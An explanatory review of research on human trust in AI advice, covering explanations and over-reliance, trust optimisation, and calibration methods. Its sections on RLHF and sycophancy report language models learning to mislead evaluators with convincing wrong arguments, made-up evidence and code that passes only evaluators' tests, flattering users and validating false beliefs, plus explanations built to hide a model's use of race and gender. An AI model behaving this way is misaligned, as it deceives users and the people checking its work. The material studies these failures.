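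People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence outperformed both the AI and unassisted people on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, while the AI scored 84% and unassisted participants 82%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any task. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer scored 88% on the beer reviews. Phrases a researcher picked by hand did no better than words picked by an algorithm, so the poor quality of automatic explanations was probably not the main problem.

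These averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation of its answer were more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions. Suppose an AI is right in 84 cases out of 100, and explanations raise people's accuracy by one percentage point in those cases but lower it by five points in the other 16. Over the 100 cases, people would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8, so their overall accuracy would barely change even though explanations make them more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

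On the law questions, people might fail to spot an error because the researcher had written a plausible argument for every option. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a competent case for it that contained no sign of the error. With the reviews, the highlighting could mislead people who used it to read faster. If a review began with praise and ended in disappointment, someone who stopped at the highlighted opening would not see how it ended.

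Few participants seem to have used explanations as their designers intended. In a sample of written comments, 42% of participants mentioned using the explanations and 9% said they used them to skim the text, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. People may not report everything they do, but these figures suggest that most didn't examine the explanations for faults.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were easy for people to recognise, so participants may have learned early on to rely on the AI less. In a sample of comments, 30% of people on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions. Explanations therefore don't always make people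 follow bad advice, especially when people know the task well enough to notice the errors themselves.

Giving reasons for two answers made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. On the reviews, the AI was still right in 18 of the 25 cases where its confidence was low, so distrusting all of those answers would often have been a mistake. People also liked explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The gaps were similar on the other tasks, again without a significant gain in accuracy.

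All these participants were online workers doing tasks that required no special training. A radiologist knows much more about tissue than most people know about judging legal arguments, so she might catch faults that they missed. But a heat map over tissue that she also finds suspicious might reassure her more easily.

### Following the AI in the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues tested this using data from the law questions. They compared participants with an ideally rational person and separated how much participants lost by following the AI too often (reliance loss) from how much they lost by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

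In every condition, participants followed the AI more often than the rational person would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss. Participants outperformed both the AI and unassisted people, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

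People can rely on an AI too much and still lose little accuracy if the extra reliance falls on close decisions. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions, and the best policy is to follow the AI on six. If she has to follow it on a seventh, she can choose the question where the decision is closest. If the AI has a 45% chance of being right on that question and she has a 50% chance, she loses 0.05 of a correct answer on average by following it. If she instead follows it on a question where it has a 10% chance and she has an 80% chance, she loses 0.7 of a correct answer on average, fourteen times as much.

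Explanations that only made Bansal and colleagues' participants more sceptical in general would therefore have recovered little of the loss. Guo and colleagues recommend designing explanations to help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail. For example, an explanation could include how often the AI has been right in similar cases, as well as how it reached this answer. Their reanalysis covers the law questions but not the reviews, where the balance between the two losses might be different.

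Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation would make no difference to their ideally rational person. She already draws every possible conclusion from the case and the AI's answer, so an explanation derived from the same information adds nothing. Real people have limited time and attention, and an explanation can help them only by making the right thing easier to work out. Highlighted words make it easier to see what influenced the AI, but a person who wants to catch errors needs an easier way to check whether the AI is right.

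### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so people will check only if the benefit seems worth the effort. An explanation encourages checking if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

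By this account, many earlier experiments were unlikely to succeed. In one, participants estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed ingredients that they would have had to estimate and add up themselves. Suppose a radiologist needs 60 seconds to read a scan and 50 seconds to check the software's explanation. Checking the explanation instead of reading the scan saves her only ten seconds, while accepting the answer unchecked saves nearly the full minute. If reading the scan took her ten minutes, a 50-second check would be much more attractive.

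Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

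In the first study, 340 people solved easy, medium or hard mazes, on grids ranging from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 squares. The researchers measured over-reliance by how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. Without explanations, people over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Explanations that highlighted routes reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too, so explanations apparently have to save a lot of effort before they change people's behaviour.

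In their further studies, people over-relied less when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted route is easy to follow by eye, for example, whereas people have to trace a written list of moves ("left, up, right") through the maze one step at a time. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, participants put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

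The same kind of explanation worked or failed depending on how much effort it saved, which counts against the view that people can't help being taken in by explanations. The results also suggest that some over-reliance is reasonable. Participants in the first study received a flat payment however many mazes they got right, so they had little reason to check an AI that was usually correct. A radiologist has much stronger reasons to check, but she also has a queue of scans and no extra time for the difficult ones.

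The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error in its route. A heat map for a wrong diagnosis can look just like one for a correct diagnosis. When it does, making the map easier to read would not make the mistake easier to find.

### Whether people can verify the answer

Fok and Weld use this difference to explain why so many experiments have failed. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough. They compare the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route through a large maze may take many attempts, but anyone can check a route by following it once.

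Their other examples involve text. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check the AI's judgment.

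Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of an AI's reasoning rarely expose its mistakes. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as it does with the film review. It may also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a careful person may then wrongly reject the answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from the beginning, so she saves no time.

An explanation can also let people confirm an answer without letting them rule it out. If the highlighted route passes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld suggest, but have not tested, that the form of the question matters too. If people had to choose the nearest of three exits, a route to one would hardly help, whereas the shortest routes to all three would let them compare.

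Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of these, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three more they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence. Explanations clearly helped people outperform both in only the remaining five, and Fok and Weld judge that these were the only explanations in the list that let people verify the answer.

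The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement, made after the results were known, of which explanations allow verification. At least one of the five successes, a study of quiz questions by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had listed it among the studies that did not show complementary performance, and noted that it doesn't give the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. A stronger test would be to classify explanations before the experiment and predict which would help.

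If Fok and Weld are right, explanations can do little for many of the decisions in which people most want them. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan over the next five years. A radiologist can confirm the software's written reason, that a patch contains small calcium deposits, but the deposits don't prove that the patient has cancer. Partial verification may still be useful. Fok and Weld expect that a maze explanation showing 90% of the route would help, because it would leave people with much less to check. Similarly, a written reason that directs the radiologist to the deposits saves her from searching for them, though she still has to judge what they mean.

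### Recent experiments and explanations in words

A 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used explanations in ordinary language and found much the same pattern as Bansal and colleagues. In it, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group received written explanations.

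The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more. This is understandable, because in practice disagreement between sources often does indicate a less reliable answer. It is more worrying that seeing the assessments disagree didn't change people's decisions, since it should have prompted them to check.

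The written explanations, too, seem to have raised accuracy mainly by making people follow the advice more. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. More encouragingly, they cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. This is the effect explanations were originally hoped to have, but it occurs only if the faulty explanation contains a contradiction that readers can see.

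Language models can now write such explanations for almost any answer. However, Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin and others, who found that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering may not reflect what produced the answer. A user could then find no fault in the written reasoning even though the process that produced the answer was flawed.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, regard this as a general problem with explanations that developers add to a model nobody understands. They argue that if such an explanation were completely accurate, people would understand the model, and if it isn't, users don't know which parts to believe. They would prefer experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their argument is conceptual and sets a high standard, since a simplified explanation can still be useful.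 But it fits the experiments in which explanations persuaded people without helping them find errors.

Fok and Weld think that when someone has a single decision to make, it matters less whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and find the proof afterwards, which doesn't make the proof any weaker. If a language model suggests a diagnosis and justifies it with a laboratory result, a doctor can look up the result and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, however the model arrived at it. An accurate description of the model's process matters more when the doctor wants to know how the model will behave with other patients.

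On the law questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a fluent argument, which suggests caution about such justifications. A researcher wrote those arguments by hand, but a language model can produce one for every wrong answer it gives. Readers would be better protected if the explanation pointed to a test result or passage they could check in a few seconds, and if they then checked it.

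## What happens when a system is designed to be trusted

The researcher who wrote the arguments for Bansal and colleagues' law questions wasn't trying to make wrong answers convincing, but a vendor that wants people to trust its product has a reason to do so. Trust optimisation means designing or selecting a system so that measured trust is as high as possible. The main argument against it is that the easiest way to raise a trust score is often to change how the system looks without changing how it works.

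### The argument against maximising a trust score

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's software surveys radiologists every quarter, and their average trust rises from 60 to 70 out of 100. The software may have become more accurate. The radiologists may have better evidence of the same accuracy, perhaps because the vendor published a clinical trial. Or the vendor may have tidied up the screen and rewritten the messages in a more confident tone. Only the first two changes give the radiologists a reason to trust the software more, but the survey result is 70 in all three cases.

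These changes also differ in cost. Retraining the model requires thousands of new scans with biopsy results, and a trial may take years, but a designer can rewrite the messages in a week. Suppose the software is right 75% of the time, and a point of trust is comparable to a point of accuracy. If improving accuracy by two points raises trust by one, and redesigning the interface for the same money raises trust by ten, a vendor that cares only about the trust score will redesign the interface.

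The first redesign raises trust from 60 to 70, closer to the 75 that is appropriate for the software. The second raises it to 80 and the third to 90. Optimising for trust can therefore help for a while if people start with too little trust, but the vendor cannot tell from the survey when to stop. Davis and colleagues, who criticise trust as a goal for explanations, call this kind of optimisation "metric hacking".

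The argument fails if presentation is fixed, or if only performance can affect the score. For example, a hospital might compare two models with identical interfaces, letting its radiologists use each for several months and see the biopsy results. If they trust one model more, that model is probably better.

Even then, people can respond only to the performance they see. In the screening programme described earlier, the software flagged 9 of 10 cancers along with 99 healthy women. Suppose the vendor raises the threshold, so that the software flags 7 cancers and 20 healthy women. The radiologists will notice the drop in false alarms within weeks, because follow-up tests quickly show when a flagged woman is healthy. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. The radiologists' trust would probably rise, although the software now misses three cancers instead of one.

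### Empty and misleading explanations

In a psychology experiment by Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but little content, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they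 are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations of how the app used those details and how certain it was.

On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. The app's median trustworthiness rating was 4 in both groups that saw explanations and 3 in the group that didn't. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the third group did. All three groups got the same recommendations, so better advice can't explain the difference in trust.

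With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive, and Eiband and colleagues report no statistical tests. One of the placebic messages also made a claim about performance, telling people that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim, which the group without explanations never saw.

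Presentation can also make people trust a system too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A vendor whose good model produces odd-looking heat maps might bring users' trust closer to the model's trustworthiness by changing the heat maps.

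An explanation can do more harm if someone designs it to hide a fault. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. It was 83% accurate on cases it had not seen.

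They also produced three explanations of the model, each a short set of rules that matched its predictions at least 97% of the time. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
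| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two wanted facts | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. The students' comments suggest that they based their decisions mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, they cared about a contract not to discriminate, and the explanation misled them about whether the model met it, even though it described the model's predictions almost perfectly.

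An explanation of a model can consist of rules that never mention race and still match the predictions of a model that uses race, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with it. In the simplest case, a permitted fact and a forbidden one always occur together. A rule based on the permitted fact will then agree with the model every time, even though the model uses only the forbidden one. Researchers often judge explanations by how closely they match a model's predictions, and by that measure this rule would get a perfect score.

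Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment shows that a vendor who tried several accurate explanations and kept the one that earned the most trust could end up with the most misleading one without intending to. It doesn't show that vendors mislead people on purpose, since Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead. Six other students could explore the model's behaviour for themselves, including how it treated different races and genders, which the misleading explanation had left out. Only one of them trusted the model.

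### Training on people's approval

Training can produce misleading explanations that nobody designed. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The ratings are meant to measure quality, but raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct can only reward answers that look correct.

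*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what this does to people's judgement. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged whether the output was right, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The 35 people who judged answers were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and the 10 who judged programs were students who knew the programming language well. They earned more for correct judgements, which gave them a reason to be careful.

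Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used ratings predicted from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the evaluators checked programs.

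| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more correct. When Wen and colleagues calculated the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, they kept the comparison fair by including only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't accepting wrong outputs out of laziness.

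The evaluators' comments suggest why they did worse. Before training, the question-answering model often made its errors easy to spot, for example by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

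Approval here means judging an output correct, which is closer to reliance than to a score on a trust questionnaire. The result still supports the argument against optimising for trust, because training made people more likely to accept the outputs without making the outputs much better. Wen and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once people optimise for it.

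They also trained models on correctness, using the known right answers. These models became more correct, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, training had improved the model's choices but not its arguments, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could easily have kept the less correct one.

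The models were small even for 2024, and only some tasks have known answers. The evaluators also had little time, and might have caught more errors with an hour for each program. But most users of AI advice don't spend that long checking it, and a radiologist with a minute for each scan can't.

### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how it affects people who ask for personal advice. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half of the versions were instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the rest to treat them as unjustified.

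People who talked to the flattering version rated its capability and reliability 8% higher, and its honesty and goodwill 9% higher. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower. They called the model fair and objective about as often as people who had talked to the critical version.

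The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because it sets flattering responses against ones insisting that the person behaved badly, rather than against neutral advice. Nobody independent judged who was right in these conflicts, so some of the reassurance may also have been deserved. A second experiment avoids that second problem by having 804 people imagine themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Trust was still 6% higher when the model's responses supported that person. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion about taking responsibility.

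Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in its default form and with three sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary test questions. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

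Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings. The default was already fairly agreeable, and more flattery may not raise ratings beyond that point.

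The participants argued about opinions and never saw the accuracy test, so the study can't show that they would knowingly prefer wrong answers. It also can't separate the effect of agreement on trust from the effect of tone, since the accuracy-first version may have sounded colder. But a developer who had only the trust ratings would have chosen the default over the accuracy-first version and unknowingly given up 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure.

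The harm to users also depends on the task. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ measurably between versions.

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less trustworthy, even though warmth seems more innocent than flattery, since a kind doctor can still give bad news. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that their accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, which makes it one of the signs people use to judge trustworthiness.

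*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the training examples were made by rewriting answers, with instructions to add empathy, reassurance and a friendly tone but keep every factual detail the same. Those instructions make the drop in reliability more surprising. The models apparently learned more than a tone of voice from the examples. Perhaps a developer could avoid the damage by having one model work out the answer and another rephrase it, since the rewriting step was meant to change the tone without changing the facts.

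### Stated aims and measured behaviour

A public failure of this kind began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update "aimed to please the user" by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

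OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it said it had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But it fits Wen and colleagues' results and concerns a product that people were using.

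OpenAI promised to change its training and to add safeguards based on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The April 2025 edition, which OpenAI cited in that first explanation, says the model should help users, not flatter them or always agree with them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. It says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It also says that people may reasonably trust an AI they can't check, much as they trust a good doctor, provided the AI is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability.

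That last condition is close to calibrated trust as Lee and See describe it. The companies do not say in these documents that they aim to maximise trust. But the documents describe what developers want from their models, so researchers have to test the models to find out how they behave.

Tests so far show a considerable gap. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions chose the answer that matched the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time; 50% would have been neutral. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. On average, the models cleared that person in 51% of cases. Their tests ended in August 2025, before Anthropic published its constitution, so they can't show whether Claude now follows it. Reddit users can also be wrong, but probably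 not half the time.

### Whether misleading products lose their users

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. If people rate flattering answers more highly, training on those ratings will produce more flattery. The company also benefits if those answers make people more likely to return. But their participants only said they would return, and what people say they will do right after one conversation is weak evidence of what they do months later.

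One reply is that products that mislead people eventually lose them. A navigation app with a lovely voice and bad directions won't keep its users for long. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments support this reply, since people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it even when it was better than the alternative. OpenAI also withdrew its update within days, although that update's flattery was unusually easy to recognise.

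But people can leave a misleading product only if they notice that it has misled them, and optimising for approval can make this harder. Before Wen and colleagues trained their question-answering model on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers. After training, they accepted 65. If users leave because of the errors they catch, the trained model would lose fewer users, despite being hardly any more accurate.

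Users may find out that an AI's advice was wrong when a program crashes or a bill arrives, but they may never find out with personal advice. Someone who decides not to apologise to a friend because a chatbot said there was nothing to apologise for never sees how the friend would have taken the apology. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that, over time, flattering AI makes dealing with other people less rewarding. If so, this harm could make users more attached to the AI.

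The reply is much stronger for buyers who measure results. A hospital can test two vendors' software on the same scans, check the results against biopsy reports, and cancel its contract with the vendor whose software misses more cancers. Vendors then have a commercial reason to improve accuracy, unless the hospital chooses by asking its radiologists which one they trust more.

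## Methods for calibrating trust, and how well they work

Even if the hospital's software did well in tests, its radiologists still need to follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Designers have tried to help people do this with confidence scores, warnings, forced pauses and second opinions from other AI systems.

Many of these methods make people follow AI advice less often, but that alone doesn't show that their trust is better calibrated. People who can't tell good advice from bad will reject more of both. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

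### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. Because the score varies from case to case, users can adjust how much they trust each answer.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether 40 people in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and gave their own answer. Then they chose between that answer and a model's. Some could see the model's answer before choosing, while others had to choose without seeing it. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

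When participants couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. When they could see the score, they switched much more often if it was above 80%, even if they couldn't see the answer itself. By this measure, showing the scores calibrated trust well, but it did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate.

This is probably because people and the model did poorly on the same cases. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence. When participants rejected a low-confidence answer, the answer they gave instead was therefore slightly less accurate on average. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few decisions.

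The radiologist in the 100-case example gained from her confidence display because she was right in 13 of the 20 disagreements where the system's confidence was low. If she had been right in only nine of them, she would have done best to follow the system every time, and the display would not have helped her. A confidence score indicates how likely the system is to be right, but the user also needs to know whether she is likely to do better.

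Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model that ignored marital status, the most informative fact, and telling those participants about the omission. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the model. The second model was almost as accurate as the first, so the advantage may have been too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues also tested feature-based explanations on nine people and found no sign that the explanations calibrated trust.

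### Calibrated scores and calibrated trust

Researchers use "calibration" for two things. A model's confidence is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so it should be right on about 90 of every 100 scans that it scores at 90%. Researchers can check this against biopsy results without involving a radiologist. A user's trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the system is, and checking that requires observing the user.

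A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated when a user's trust is not, and vice versa. If the software is right on only 70 of the 100 scans it scored at 90%, it is overconfident. A radiologist who has learned to read its "90%" as 70% has calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Another radiologist might ignore accurate scores and trust every result equally.

Calibrated scores can also fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Software that is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" on every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which answers to reject.

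In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. They asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for some participants, 70% for others and 80% for the rest. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI realised that its scores were too high.

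A second experiment, with another 126 people, added guidance and feedback during ten practice photographs. The researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. Participants also learned after each photograph whether the answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. They then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table compares the rates of misuse and disuse that the researchers reported for the two experiments.

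| AI's average confidence | Support | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |

With support, about three quarters of participants recognised that the AI was overconfident. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve. They seem to have overcorrected. They adopted the AI's advice 46% of the time, compared with 59% for people who had the same support and an equally accurate but well-calibrated AI.

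When the AI was underconfident, participants learned that it was better than its scores suggested, which should have raised their trust in its answers. Instead, they trusted its answers less than people without this support did, apparently taking the inaccurate scores as a sign that the answers were also unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine somewhat as they would judge a colleague, whose low confidence can look like a lack of skill.

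Because the two experiments ran separately, differences between their participants could explain some of these changes. The support also combined a warning with feedback, so the results can't show what either would do alone. But in both experiments, people shown accurate scores gained more than people shown inaccurate ones, whether or not they had support. A hospital that knows its software's scores are ten points too high would probably do better to correct them before displaying them than to warn its radiologists. It would have to work out the correction again when it changed scanners, since the error might then be different.

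### Comparing the AI with the user

In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), Ma, Lei and colleagues used participants' earlier answers to estimate how likely each was to be right on a given case. The AI's confidence score leaves this out, and people are often poor judges of it themselves. The study used the same income task as Zhang and colleagues.

Participants first judged 20 cases alone. The software fitted simple rules to their answers, such as a rule that people with a certain education and occupation earn more than $50,000. Participants then corrected any rules that didn't match their reasoning. For each new case, the software found similar past cases with known incomes and applied the participant's rules to them. If the rules gave the right answer on most of those cases, the participant was probably good at cases of this kind.

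The researchers then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence and used the comparison in three designs. The final analysis included 289 people. Each person used one of the three designs, saw only the AI's answer and confidence, or worked alone. The AI was right 70% of the time.

| Design | What the user sees | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case only | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
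| Direct display | The AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The AI's answer at once if the AI is likelier to be right, otherwise only after the user has answered | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | The AI's answer only if the AI is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

People using any of the three new designs did better on average than people who saw only the AI's confidence, but the difference was statistically significant only for the adaptive workflow. People using the two adaptive designs agreed with the AI significantly less when it was wrong than those who saw only its confidence, and there was no significant difference when it was right. The adaptive designs therefore seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad.

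That second result is less impressive than it looks. People working alone already gave the same answer as the AI in 80% of the cases where it was right, so ignoring it could not lower their accuracy much in those cases. The adaptive recommendation hid the AI's answer when the software estimated that the user was more likely to be right. When the hidden answer was correct, people did worse than with the other two designs.

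Users also have to accept a machine's estimate of their ability. Of those who saw both estimates, about a third said they followed whichever was higher, and a quarter said they ignored both. One participant complained that the AI "did not actually know about me". People rated the direct display and the adaptive workflow as more complex than the plain confidence display.

A hospital could estimate its radiologists' chances of reading a scan correctly more directly, by comparing their past readings with biopsy results. It would need enough past scans of each kind, read without the software's help. A radiologist might also reasonably worry about what else her managers would do with the figures.

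### Explaining the limits at the start

Confidence scores and comparisons appear with each case. It takes less work to explain the system's limits once, before people start using it, so that their initial trust is about right.

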